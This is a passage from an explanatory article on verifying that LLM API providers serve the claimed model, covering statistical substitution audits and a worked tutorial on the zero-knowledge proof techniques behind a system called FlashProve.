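Conversely, honest services can differ from one another even when they run the same model. In a live check of one open model at several hosts, the same researchers could tell 14 of 15 pairs of hosts apart. They attributed the differences to quantization and low-level software. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* found that harmless changes in settings, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit, caused false alarms in up to 31% of audits of Claude Sonnet 5.5. Instructions about style or format, such as answering in lowercase, caused false alarms for a genuine DeepSeek model almost every time.

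An auditor can allow for this by raising the threshold until every reasonable configuration passes, but then real substitution may pass as well. *API-TAIL* raised the thresholds of two older tests this way, and with 200 requests, neither test ever caught a service that replaced 10% of its answers. The paper's own method scores how surprising each answer would be if the named model had written it, adjusts for the temperature that best fits the whole batch, and counts the answers that still look out of place. It caught between 33% and 100% of cases involving the main substitutes, and it falsely flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 7% of the time. However, it never detected the substitution when an older Qwen model from the developer's own platform replaced 10% of the answers to ordinary user requests.

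Long conversations also cause false alarms, because earlier text changes how a model tends to answer. One Gemma model that Tian tested picked 3 as its random digit 94% of the time in a new conversation, but usually picked 7 after a long one. When Tian compared answers from long conversations with references from new ones, the standard equality test rejected the genuine model in 55% to 100% of trials, for all nine models. Text classifiers also become less reliable when one model continues a conversation that another began. Tian's remedy is to send the same conversation to the official model and compare the replies. On two closed models, this reduced false alarms to 5.6% and caught 81% of substitutions after four exchanges.

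All of these comparisons need a trusted source. API-TAIL and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) both need the model's weights. The second checks where the service's answer ranks among many answers from the auditor's own copy. For a closed model, an auditor can compare a reseller with the maker's API, but has no independent source for checking the maker and can only compare the maker's service with its own past. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) does this by following the probability that a model gives to a single token. The method can detect one step of further training and costs a thousandth as much as earlier ones. It works only if the provider returns these probabilities, and in March 2025 Anthropic's API did not. It can show that something changed, but not whether the model was the right one to begin with,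 and ordinary updates also trigger it.

Finally, a provider that can recognise a test may treat it differently from ordinary traffic, so a pass reveals little about what other customers receive. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a pass as a lack of evidence for substitution, not as proof that the model is genuine.

### Cost and access

Output tests are cheap. An audit with the five-question test costs 0.3 to 4.8 cents, and building the stored reference adds at most 96 cents for the models the researchers priced. The most expensive single audit by Gao and colleagues cost 93 cents.

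These tests also need no cooperation from the provider, so a customer can test a reseller without warning, even one that would never agree to publish a commitment. They can also detect bad service even when the reseller runs the right weights. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers who must use a reseller to send it at least 24 LLMmap questions and run an equality test before starting. They then advise mixing a few test questions into the work every day or every few thousand requests, in case the reseller changes the model later.

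## How a short proof can replace rerunning a computation

The surest way to check a computation is to repeat it, but most customers can't rerun the model that answered them. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have developed proofs that a verifier can check with far less work than the computation took. These proofs have a tiny chance of error, and the prover has to do much more work to produce them.

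### Completeness, soundness, succinctness and zero-knowledge

Take the law firm that asked model M whether a contract contains a termination clause. The provider sends back "Yes" and a proof.

Without completeness, an honest provider's proof might fail the check, and the firm might wrongly accuse the provider. Without soundness, a provider might be able to run a smaller model, falsely claim to have run the larger one, and still produce a proof that passes. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a checking program that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound.

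Succinctness means that the proof is short and quick to check compared with the computation. If the provider sent a record of every multiplication M performed, that proof would be complete and sound but not succinct, because the firm would have to redo all the multiplications to check it. *From Extractable Collision Resistance to Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments of Knowledge* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2011) describes the goal as a proof for which the verifier's work hardly depends on the size of the computation. Alessandro Chiesa, now one of FlashProve's developers, co-wrote the paper.

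Without zero-knowledge, customers could gradually piece together the secret weights from the proofs. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) gives the usual definition, which is that the verifier gains no information it could not have generated on its own. To show that a proof system meets this definition, cryptographers write a program called a simulator, which imitates the proofs without access to the secret. If nobody can tell the imitations from real proofs, the real ones can't contain anything useful about the secret. According to 孙, FlashProve's proofs hide the weights, the intermediate results and the choice of experts, but not the model's architecture.

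zkSNARK stands for "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". Cryptographers call a proof an argument when forging it is possible in principle but would take an unrealistic amount of computing power.

The proof must be an argument "of knowledge" because a commitment is much shorter than the weights. There are far more possible sets of weights than possible commitments, so many sets must share the same commitment, and some of them would probably answer "No" to the firm's question. Proving that such weights exist would therefore not show that the provider's model gave that answer. An argument of knowledge shows that the provider has weights that match the commitment and give the answer. Since nobody can feasibly find a second matching set, those must be the weights the provider committed to.

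### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

Most of the work in a language model is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a prover multiplies these two and reports the result as C:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

Each inner bracket is a row. The bottom-right entry of C comes from the second row of A and the second column of B: 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. The verifier could compute all four entries this way, but a check published by the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds in 1977 takes less computation. Thaler (2022) uses it near the start of *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, a textbook on these proof systems, to show the power of randomness.

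The verifier picks a random vector r, say (1, 2), and multiplies both sides of the claim AB = C by it. On the left, it starts with B:

Br = (5 × 1 + 6 × 2, 7 × 1 + 8 × 2) = (17, 23)

A(Br) = (1 × 17 + 2 × 23, 3 × 17 + 4 × 23) = (63, 143)

On the right:

Cr = (19 × 1 + 22 × 2, 43 × 1 + 50 × 2) = (63, 143)

The two results agree. If the prover had reported 51 instead of 50, Cr would have been (63, 145), and the verifier would have known C was wrong without computing AB.

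The check saves nothing with matrices this small. But for two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, the schoolbook method takes a trillion multiplications. The check takes 300 million, about 3,300 times fewer, because it multiplies a matrix by a vector three times instead of multiplying the two matrices.

The prover must not know r before it commits to C. If it knew that r would be (1, 2), it could change the second row of C from (43, 50) to (45, 49). Both numbers are wrong, but 45 × 1 + 49 × 2 is still 143, so the check would pass.

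An error is less likely to go unnoticed if the entries of r come from a larger range of numbers. If the entries could only be 0 or 1, the check would miss the changed 50 whenever the second entry was 0, which is half the time.

### Arithmetic in a finite field

Proof systems use a finite field, which is a finite set of numbers in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division (except by zero) all work. The simplest kind consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime, and each operation's result is replaced by its remainder after division by p. This stops numbers from growing ever longer during long calculations. It also makes it possible to pick a number uniformly at random, which can't be done with ordinary whole numbers because they have no upper limit.

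With p = 11, for example, 7 + 5 = 1, because 12 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, and 7 × 5 = 2, because 35 leaves a remainder of 2. Division gives exact answers, though they can look odd: 7 ÷ 2 = 9, because 2 × 9 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 7.

When the matrix check is done in a finite field with p elements, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. If C is wrong, then C − AB has at least one row that isn't all zeros, and the check misses the error only if multiplying that row by r gives zero. Suppose the row is (4, 6), so that the equation is 4r₁ + 6r₂ = 0. For any r₁, exactly one value of r₂ satisfies it, and a verifier that picks both entries at random from the field has a 1/p chance of picking that value. The same argument works for any row with a nonzero entry, so the bound holds however large the matrices are and however many entries are wrong.

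That is about one in a thousand with p = 1,009, and about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ with a prime near 2¹²⁸. The prime must also be larger than the numbers in the calculation, because 143 and 143 + p are the same number in the field.

Most of the methods below rely on a fact about polynomials, which are expressions such as 2x² + 12x + 18. Two different polynomials of degree d (the highest power of x) have the same value for at most d values of x. If a verifier compares them at a random x from a field of size p, the probability that their values match is therefore at most d/p. This means a verifier can detect a difference between two very long lists of numbers with a single comparison, by using each list as the coefficients of a polynomial.

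### The sumcheck protocol

To use Freivalds' check, the verifier needs both A and B. In a language model, one of the two matrices usually contains secret weights, and just reading all the weights of a model like Llama 4 Maverick would be a lot of work. The sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in the early 1990s, reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a single value. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* credits it with showing that interactive proofs were far more powerful than researchers had believed.

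The bottom-right entry of C is a sum of two products, 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. To check it by sumcheck, the prover and verifier replace each pair of numbers with a straight line:

- a(x) = 3 + x, which is 3 at x = 0 and 4 at x = 1
- b(x) = 6 + 2x, which is 6 at x = 0 and 8 at x = 1

The products are the values of g(x) = a(x) × b(x) at x = 0 and x = 1. The prover multiplies this out and sends g(x) = 2x² + 12x + 18. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 18 + 32 = 50. It then picks a random x, say 5, and checks that the prover's polynomial gives the same value as a(5) × b(5) = 8 × 16 = 128, which it does.

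Suppose the prover claimed that the sum was 51. It would have to send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 51, such as 2x² + 13x + 18. At x = 5 this gives 133, and the verifier would reject it. Any false polynomial the prover chose could match the true one at no more than two values of x, so the claim would pass with probability at most 2/p.

With more products, the protocol takes more rounds, and each round halves the number of products left. For example, the sum 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 + 5 × 7 + 6 × 9 = 139 has four products, so two variables, x and y, each 0 or 1, are enough to number them. The expressions a = 3 + 2x + y and b = 6 + x + 2y give the two factors of each product. At x = 1 and y = 0, they give 5 and 7.

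| Step | Prover sends | Verifier checks | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4x² + 35x + 50 | 50 + 89 = 139, the claimed sum | x = 2, which gives 136 |
| 2 | 2y² + 22y + 56 | 56 + 80 = 136 | y = 5, which gives 216 |
| 3 | – | a × b = 12 × 18 = 216 | – |

In the first step, the prover adds up the products for both values of y and leaves x as a variable. Once the verifier fixes x at 2, only two products remain, and the second step handles them the same way. A sum of 1,024 products takes ten rounds, and the prover sends three numbers in each, 30 in total. A false claim passes with probability at most 20/p. To check a whole matrix product, the verifier can ask for a random combination of all the entries of C and run the protocol once on that.

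FlashProve makes heavy use of sumcheck. A single inference involves about 2,000 runs of it, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*.

In the last step, the verifier needs the values of a and b at the random point. It can compute the value that comes from the user's text. The other comes from the secret weights, so the prover has to report it, and a dishonest prover would report whatever number made the check succeed. To prevent this, the prover has to commit to the weights beforehand, in a form that lets the verifier check one value later.

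### Commitment by hash tree

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value called a hash, typically 256 bits long. Changing one letter of the data gives a completely different hash. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly recover the data from its hash or find two pieces of data with the same hash. The hash of a model's weights can therefore serve as a commitment to them.

Checking a plain hash, however, requires all the data. Ralph Merkle's hash tree, invented in the late 1970s, avoids this. For eight blocks of data, the prover hashes each block, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four new hashes. It repeats this to get two hashes and then one, called the root, which is the commitment.

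If the verifier later asks for the third block, the prover sends it with three hashes, one each for the fourth block, the first pair of blocks, and the last four blocks. The verifier uses these to recompute the root and compares it with the published one. With about a billion blocks, the prover would need to send only 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

A plain hash still lets someone who guesses the data confirm the guess. For example, a rival who suspects that a closed model is a copy of an open one can build the same tree from the open weights and compare the roots. To prevent this, the prover can add a random number to each block before hashing it. The commitment then doesn't help anyone test a guess (it is hiding), and the prover still can't change the data (it is binding).

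The verifier also needs a way to catch small changes. Among a million committed numbers, 100 random checks would find a single wrong one only once in 10,000 attempts. So the prover first encodes the numbers in a way that spreads every change over most of the table. In a Reed–Solomon code, a widely used method, the numbers become the coefficients of a polynomial, and the prover writes down its values at many points. The row (3, 4) gives 3 + 4x, and an altered row (3, 5) gives 3 + 5x. In the field with p = 11, their values are:

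| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4x | 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 + 5x | 3 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 9 |

The original rows differ in one of their two numbers, but the encoded rows differ in ten of their eleven places. For long lists, if the table is four times as long as the data, the encodings of any two different lists differ in more than three quarters of their positions. A comparison at one random position then misses the difference less than a quarter of the time, and 64 such comparisons all miss it with probability below 2⁻¹²⁸. A real proof system must also check that the prover's table is a valid encoding, or close to one, which takes further rounds.

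FlashProve's provider encodes the weights before committing to them, 孙 reports, though the account doesn't name the code.

### Interactive oracle proofs

In each round of an interactive oracle proof, the verifier sends random numbers and the prover answers with a new long table. Cryptographers call a table an "oracle" if the verifier can query it without having to read it in full. ZKProof's *Information Theoretic Proof Systems Part II* (2020) explains that the verifier can save all its queries for the end, when it looks up a few positions in each table.

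For a language model, the prover could first commit to tables of intermediate results, such as the output of each layer. The verifier would then send random numbers that combine thousands of separate claims about those results into a few sums. The two parties would check these sums by sumcheck, leaving a few claims about the values of committed polynomials at random points. The verifier would test those claims by looking up positions in the tables.

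Earlier systems used a single long table, called a probabilistically checkable proof. In 1994, Micali showed how to use a hash function to turn such a table into a short proof, but the tables were too complicated and required too much computation to build in practice. ZKProof attributes later efficiency gains largely to the extra rounds, which allow simpler designs. *Interactive Oracle Proofs* set out the model and a general method for making these exchanges non-interactive. Another group independently developed the same idea and called it "probabilistically checkable interactive proofs".

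The prover builds a hash tree for each table and sends only the root, then later reveals the entries the verifier asks for. Because the root fixes the whole table, the prover can't change the table after seeing the questions. FlashProve follows this general plan. Razzaq describes it as using hash functions to turn an interactive oracle proof into a cryptographic one.

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the prover uses a hash tree to commit to a record of the model's computation, then opens a few randomly chosen entries. This takes much less computation than a full proof but gives a weaker guarantee, since the verifier checks only part of the record.

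### Replacing the verifier's questions with hashes

So far the prover and verifier have had to exchange messages, so a provider with millions of customers would need a separate exchange with each one. The messages would also be useless as evidence. If the law firm showed them to a court, the provider could reply that the firm had agreed on the "random" questions with someone in advance and invented the answers.

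Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to avoid this back-and-forth in 1986. The verifier's messages in these protocols are only random numbers, so the prover can generate them by hashing everything it has sent so far. In the matrix example, it would hash A, B and C and take r from the result. The verifier repeats the hashing to confirm that the prover used the right r. The whole exchange then fits into one message, which anyone can check at any time.

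The hash prevents the forgery that used r = (1, 2). If the prover changes the second row of C to (45, 49), the hash changes and gives a different r, and the forged row almost certainly fails the check with that r. This works only if the hash covers everything the prover might want to change. If the programmer left C out of the hash, the prover could compute r from A and B and then choose a false C to fit it.

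A dishonest prover can still make repeated attempts in private. It makes a false claim, computes the hash and checks whether the claim would pass the resulting questions. If not, it changes some detail and tries again. With a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt, an ordinary laptop could forge a proof in about a second. The same odds might be good enough in a live exchange, because every failed attempt would expose the prover. Non-interactive proofs need much smaller error probabilities because a failed attempt only wastes the prover's time.

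The security of this step is partly assumed. Cryptographers have proved the step secure when the hash function is a random oracle, an idealised function that returns a fresh random value for each new input. Real systems use an ordinary hash function, and Arnon and Yogev note in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (2025) that security is then "merely assumed to carry over". Researchers have designed protocols for which it does not. These examples don't show a flaw in any particular system, but they are a reason to treat soundness as very well supported rather than certain.

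### What 128-bit security means, and quantum computers

A system has 128-bit security if the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, or 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a trillion steps a second, a computer would need about ten billion billion years to finish the attack. FlashProve's developers aimed for this level in their tests, according to 孙.

The weakest part of a system determines its security level. A larger field reduces the chance that a false claim survives sumcheck, and more queries reduce the chance that the verifier overlooks a false table. The hash function must also be strong enough. To find two inputs with the same 256-bit hash, an attacker needs about 2¹²⁸ attempts, the square root of the number of possible hashes, because each new hash can match any earlier one, so systems with 128-bit security commonly use 256-bit hashes.

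Many other zkSNARKs use elliptic curves, on which some calculations are easy to do but apparently very hard to reverse. These zkSNARKs can produce much shorter proofs than hash-based systems. But someone with a large enough quantum computer could reverse those calculations, using an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994, and then forge proofs.

Hash functions have no known structure of this kind for a quantum computer to exploit. The best general attack is Grover's search algorithm, which reduces the number of attempts to roughly its square root. A forger who needs 2¹²⁸ attempts on an ordinary computer would need about 2⁶⁴ on a quantum one, mostly run one after another. This would weaken hash functions far less than quantum attacks would weaken elliptic curves, but a designer who wanted the full 128 bits of security against quantum attacks would still have to choose stricter settings.

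Some theory supports this expectation. Spooner's 2020 thesis, *Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments for Arithmetic Circuits*, presents hash-based proofs that are secure even when the attacker can query the idealised hash function with a quantum computer. The proofs also need no private setup, unlike some elliptic-curve systems, in which someone must generate secret numbers and then destroy them, because anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs.

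FlashProve relies on the hash function BLAKE2 and uses no elliptic curves, 杨 reports. Anthropic says this gives it post-quantum security.

### Adding a mask to hide the secret

A succinct proof can still leak information. In the first sumcheck example, the verifier was meant to learn only that the sum was 50. But the prover's polynomial, 2x² + 12x + 18, also revealed the two products, 18 and 32. If the verifier knew that the user's numbers were 3 and 4, it could divide the products by them to recover the weights, 6 and 8.

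*On Probabilistic Checking in Perfect Zero Knowledge* (2016) and *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (2017) describe a remedy. Before the protocol starts, the prover commits to a random polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to zero. This is the mask. Suppose it is 5x² + x − 3, which is −3 at 0 and 3 at 1. The verifier replies with a random number, say 4, and the two run sumcheck on 4 times the original polynomial plus the mask:

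4 × (2x² + 12x + 18) + (5x² + x − 3) = 13x² + 49x + 69

At 0 and 1 this gives 69 and 131, which add up to 200, or 4 × 50. The verifier can confirm the sum as before, but it can't recover 18 and 32 without the mask. In a finite field, a different mask could have produced 69 from any other first product.

The random multiplier protects against a dishonest mask. Suppose the true sum is 50 and the prover wants to claim it is 51. It could try to make up the difference with a mask whose values don't add up to zero. With a multiplier of 4, the claimed total would be 204 and the true total 200, so the mask would have to add up to 4. But the prover must commit to the mask before it learns the multiplier, so its chance of choosing the right number is 1/p.

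At the end of sumcheck, the verifier still needs the original polynomial's value at a random point, which can also leak information. So when a complete system opens values from the committed tables, it must hide those too, for example by mixing random numbers into the data before encoding it.

*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by Rahul Dalal, another of FlashProve's developers, describes VEIL, a method from the company Succinct for adding zero-knowledge to hash-based proof systems. VEIL masks the parts of the proof that involve hashing and uses a small zero-knowledge proof for the rest, which increases the prover's work by only about 3%.

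### Why neural networks are awkward to prove

Sumcheck and similar methods work best on computations that consist of additions and multiplications. Matrix products fit this well, but a language model also does many things that finite-field arithmetic can't express directly. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), which describes a proof system for large models, lists several:

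- normalization, which rescales a layer's numbers to a standard size
- softmax, which turns scores into probabilities
- SiLU, a smooth curve that a model applies to individual numbers
- top-k selection, which picks the highest scores and is how a mixture-of-experts model chooses its experts

Even rounding is difficult to prove, because division in a finite field never rounds, as 7 ÷ 2 = 9 showed. A model that works in whole numbers has to scale its results down after each matrix product, or they would keep growing. Suppose it divides 143 by 16 and rounds to the nearest whole number, 9. To justify this result, the prover can add half the divisor to 143 and supply a quotient and a remainder: 143 + 8 = 151 = 16 × 9 + 7. The verifier can check this equation with one multiplication and one addition.

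The verifier must check not only the equation but also that the remainder is between 0 and 15. Otherwise a dishonest prover could claim that the answer was 8, because 151 is also 16 × 8 + 23. A person can easily see whether a remainder is in that range, but a finite field has no order. In the field with p = 11, for example, −1 and 10 are the same number, so it makes no sense to ask whether that number is more or less than 5. Choosing the highest-scoring token raises the same problem on a larger scale. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, the prover must show that the chosen token's score is at least as high as those of the other 151,999.

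A lookup argument solves this with a table of permitted values, in this case the numbers from 0 to 15. The prover shows that every remainder it used is in the table. Suppose it used 7, 7 and 2. It reports that it used table entry 7 twice and entry 2 once, and the verifier picks a random number z. The following must then be true:

1/(z − 7) + 1/(z − 7) + 1/(z − 2) = 2/(z − 7) + 1/(z − 2)

The left side has one fraction for each remainder, and the right side has one for each table entry used. If a remainder were 23, the left side would contain 1/(z − 23). The right side could not contain that fraction because 23 isn't in the table, so the two sides would differ for almost every z. Both sides are sums, so the prover and verifier can use sumcheck to check them even when there are millions of remainders.

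The same method handles smooth functions such as SiLU. The table lists every possible input next to its output, and the prover shows that each pair it used is in the table. For a 16-bit input, the table has 65,536 rows. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) combines sumcheck with lookup arguments in this way to cover all the operations of two small language models, GPT-2 and Gemma 3.

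Some operations are easier to check than to perform. Normalization usually involves a square root, which is hard to compute using only additions and multiplications. But the prover can find the root by any method and supply the answer. The verifier can then confirm, for example, that the square root of 150, rounded down, is 12 by checking that 12² = 144 is no more than 150 and 13² = 169 is more.

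Floating-point arithmetic, which models normally use, is harder to handle. A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and the computer rounds after each step. In the common 16-bit format, the numbers just above 2,048 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 2,048 therefore gives 2,048, and adding another 1 still gives 2,048. But if the computer adds the two 1s first, the total is 2,050.

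A graphics chip splits long sums among many small processors, and the order in which it adds the parts can depend on the chip, the software and the number of requests in the batch, so two honest runs of the same model can differ. *TOPLOC*, a method that checks compact fingerprints of a model's intermediate results, is designed to tolerate such differences. The kind of cryptographic proof described here can't, because two numbers in a finite field can only be equal or different, not close. To prove a floating-point computation exactly, the prover would have to fix the order of every addition and justify every rounding step.

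Most proof systems avoid this by converting the model to whole numbers. A sum of whole numbers is the same in any order, as long as it doesn't exceed the size of the field. If each of 5,000 products is at most 127 × 127, the total is at most about 81 million, well below a field size of two billion. 孙 reports that FlashProve also converts the model to whole numbers, and that its proofs cover the converted model's matrix products, rounding and non-linear functions.

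## How FlashProve proves an answer, step by step

FlashProve works in two phases. In the offline phase, which happens once per model, the provider turns the weights into a commitment. In the online phase, the provider makes a proof for a particular request and the customer checks it. The example is again the law firm's question about the termination clause, this time assuming that M has the same design as Llama 4 Maverick.

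### The statement proved

In its summary, Anthropic describes the goal as proving that each response came from the model the provider committed to. But according to 孙, each proof in the company's main test covers only the first output token after the prompt, and shows that the committed model gives that token its highest score.

Call the commitment C, the input text x and the checked token y. The provider proves that it knows weights W, and random numbers r that it mixed in to hide them, such that:

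- C = Commit(W, r)
- score(W, x, y) ≥ score(W, x, v) for every token v in the vocabulary

The first line ties the proof to the published commitment. The second requires that y be a token greedy decoding could choose, meaning no other token has a higher score. Maverick's vocabulary has 202,048 tokens, so if y is "Yes", its score must be at least as high as the scores of the other 202,047, including "No".

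M's whole answer was "Yes", so the firm only needs a proof about one token. If M had written "Yes, in clause 7", the same proof would check "Yes" but not the clause number.

| Known to the verifier | Hidden from the verifier |
|---|---|
| The model's architecture | The weights |
| The commitment | The intermediate values of the computation |
| The input and the checked output | Which experts ran |

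The left column has consequences for both sides. The firm must have exactly the text that M processed, including any instructions that an app put before the question, because changing even one token changes x. It doesn't have to publish the contract, but it does have to share it with any court it wants to convince. The provider has to reveal the model's architecture, such as the number and size of the layers. This would reveal nothing new about Meta's Maverick, whose design is already public, but developers of closed models usually keep such details to themselves.

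The statement is purely about arithmetic and doesn't specify a date or machine. A provider can therefore prove it hours after sending the answer, on different hardware from what was used to generate the answer.

### The offline phase

The provider first encodes M's weights, which spreads any change to them over most of a much larger table. It then computes the commitment from this encoding. In Anthropic's test this took about 39 minutes, and 孙 reports that the provider keeps about 2.15 gigabytes of files from it.

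These files are less than 1% of the size of the weights, which take up about 232 gigabytes in the form FlashProve uses, so they are far too small to hold the encoded weights. The provider presumably keeps only the parts that are slow to rebuild, such as the upper levels of a hash tree, and recomputes the rest from the weights as needed.

Before its first check, the firm downloads the commitment, an offline proof and a linking proof. 孙 gives their total size as 6.24 megabytes and Pogorelec gives 6.5. The figures probably differ only in units, because 6.24 megabytes of 1,048,576 bytes each equal 6.54 megabytes of a million bytes each. 孙 doesn't explain what the two proofs establish. At this stage a verifier needs evidence that the committed table is a valid encoding, or close to one, and the offline proof may supply it.

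The provider can reuse these files for every later request to M, but a commitment that hides the weights stops hiding them after enough of it has been opened. For example, suppose the secret is 6 in the field with p = 11. The provider adds a random multiple of x, say 4x, and commits to a table of the values of 6 + 4x at every point except x = 0, where the value would be the secret itself. At x = 2 the value is 14, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11. A customer who sees only this 3 learns nothing about the secret, because every possible secret fits it with some multiple of x. But if the provider later opens the table at x = 5, where the value is 4, the customer has two points on the line and can work out that its value at x = 0 is 6.

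Using more random numbers protects the secret for more openings, but always for a limited number. This is probably why Solberg gives a maximum number of batches for each FlashProve commitment. After that, the provider has to make a new commitment to the same weights.

### Sending the answer before the proof

Now the firm sends its contract and question. The provider runs M on its usual servers, with its usual software, and sends back "Yes". It also stores the full text of the exchange.

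The reply arrives before its proof, although Constantin writes that each reply comes with one. FlashProve uses post-hoc proving, in which separate hardware later uses the stored record to repeat the computation and make the proof. Otherwise the firm would have to wait for the proof, which took close to a minute for a single request in Anthropic's test. The drawback is that the firm may act on a false answer before it finds out that there is no proof.

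Waiting also reduces the prover's work, because the prover can process the prompt and the finished reply together in one prefill pass. The scores at each position depend only on the tokens before it, so for "Yes, in clause 7", one pass gives the scores for the token after the prompt, the token after "Yes", the token after the comma and so on.

Processing all the tokens together takes about as many multiplications as writing the reply token by token, but a graphics chip does them much faster in parallel. The chip loads a block of weights once and applies it to every token, instead of loading the weights again for each new token. Processing the tokens together also gives the prover large, regular tables, which suit sumcheck because one run of the protocol can check a matrix product for a thousand tokens.

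### Recording the computation

As the prover repeats the computation, it records a trace, a list of the intermediate results the proof must justify. According to Sun, the trace includes matrix products, rounding and non-linear operations.

A toy model with two input numbers, one layer of two values, and two possible output tokens is small enough to trace by hand. Suppose the firm's question becomes the numbers (3, 5). The layer's secret weights are (4, 1) for its first value and (−6, 3) for its second. The model divides each weighted sum by 4, rounds to the nearest whole number, and replaces negative numbers with zero. The output weights are (5, 2) for "Yes" and (3, 7) for "No".

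| Step | Values in the trace | What the prover must show |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix product | 17 and −3 | They are the products of (3, 5) with the committed weights |
| Rounding | 4 and −1, both with remainder 3 | 17 + 2 = 4 × 4 + 3 and −3 + 2 = 4 × (−1) + 3, with remainders between 0 and 3 |
| Non-linear function | 4 and 0 | 4 stays 4, and −1 becomes 0 |
| Matrix product | 20 for "Yes", 12 for "No" | They are the products of (4, 0) with the committed weights |
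| Choice of token | "Yes" | 20 − 12 = 8 is not negative |

Suppose the provider had answered "No" and wanted a proof for it. If it wrote (0, 4) instead of (4, 0) in the third row, the scores would become 8 for "Yes" and 28 for "No", and the last two rows would follow correctly. But the third row would be wrong, because the function doesn't turn 4 into 0 or −1 into 4. The provider could change the second row to fit, but then the division would be wrong. Wherever it makes the change, some row will no longer follow from the row before it, and the first row has to match both the commitment and the firm's own text.

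The real trace is very large. Maverick has 48 layers, each with 40 attention heads, which compare each token with itself and the tokens before it. For 1,024 tokens, each head makes 524,800 comparisons, which comes to about a billion across the whole model. Each comparison produces a score that needs its own rounding and softmax steps. The provider doesn't share the trace with the firm, because the firm could use it to work out the weights, as anyone could in the toy model.

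### Proving only the experts that ran

Half of Maverick's layers divide their weights among experts. Each of these 24 layers has 128 routed experts and one shared expert. Every token passes through the shared expert and the routed expert that the router scores highest.

孙 reports that FlashProve records only the experts that ran, along with the choice of expert. This is the biggest saving in the design. The routed experts contain about 387 billion of Maverick's 400.7 billion parameters, but a token uses less than 1% of those 387 billion. If the prover ran each token through every expert, it would do about 25 times as many multiplications.

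For each token, the prover uses only the roughly 17 billion parameters that are active, as Pogorelec writes. (Solberg's figure of 16.15 billion probably leaves out the table that turns input tokens into numbers, which has about a billion parameters.) But different tokens go to different experts, so a full request uses nearly all of the model's weights. If the router spread 1,024 tokens evenly at random, the chance that a given expert received none of them would be about 1 in 3,000. Using only some of the parameters for each token reduces the prover's arithmetic, but the prover still needs access to the whole model.

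The prover must also show that the router chose correctly. Otherwise, a dishonest provider could use M's real weights but send tokens to the wrong experts, and get an answer that M would never give. With 128 choices in each of 24 layers, a single token has about 4 × 10⁵⁰ possible routes. Some of them might well lead to "No", and a provider could try routes until it found one that did.

To verify the choice of expert, the proof has to cover the router's scores, which are also computed from committed weights, and show that the chosen expert's score is the highest. Suppose a layer had four experts, with scores of 12, 31, 7 and 25. The second expert should run, and subtracting each score from 31 gives 19, 0, 24 and 6, none of them negative. If the prover claimed that the fourth expert should run, the differences from 25 would be 13, −6, 18 and 0. In a finite field with p elements, −6 is represented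 as the very large number p − 6, so the false claim would fail a check that every difference lies in a small range, say from 0 to 63.

FlashProve does this without revealing the router's choice of expert. The choices depend on the router's secret weights, and each choice among 128 experts can reveal up to 7 bits of information. Over 24 layers and 1,024 tokens, that comes to as much as 21 kilobytes per request, which a customer could collect over many requests to build a copy of the router. The simplest way to hide the choice would be to run all 128 experts for every token and multiply 127 of the results by zero, but that would give up the saving. FlashProve's method is harder to design because it must keep the work proportional to the experts that ran without revealing which ones they were.

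### Streaming the weights

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, about a third of what the weights take up. FlashProve keeps the weights in the host computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper, and sends them to the chip in segments of about one layer each. It also divides the trace into segments, so the chip never has to hold the whole computation. One H100 and about 290 gigabytes of host memory are then enough.

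Streaming the weights would be a slow way to write replies. At 4 bits per weight, Maverick uses about 8 gigabytes of weights to generate each token. The connection between an H100 and its host carries at most about 64 gigabytes a second in each direction, so a server that streamed all of these weights for every token could write only about eight tokens a second for one user.

The prover works on finished text, so it can spread the transfer of weights over many tokens. Sending all 232 gigabytes takes at least 3.6 seconds, but in a batch of 24 full requests, one pass covers 24,576 tokens, which is about 9 megabytes per token instead of 8 gigabytes. Even if the prover needs several passes, the transfer takes a small part of the nearly four minutes that such a batch took in Anthropic's test.

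### Proving requests in batches

The prover can hold the firm's request until other customers send requests to M, then prove them together, up to 64 at a time. Razzaq notes that FlashProve's performance guide describes batches of 64 as unreliable on chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, which helps explain why Anthropic's headline figures are for batches of 24.

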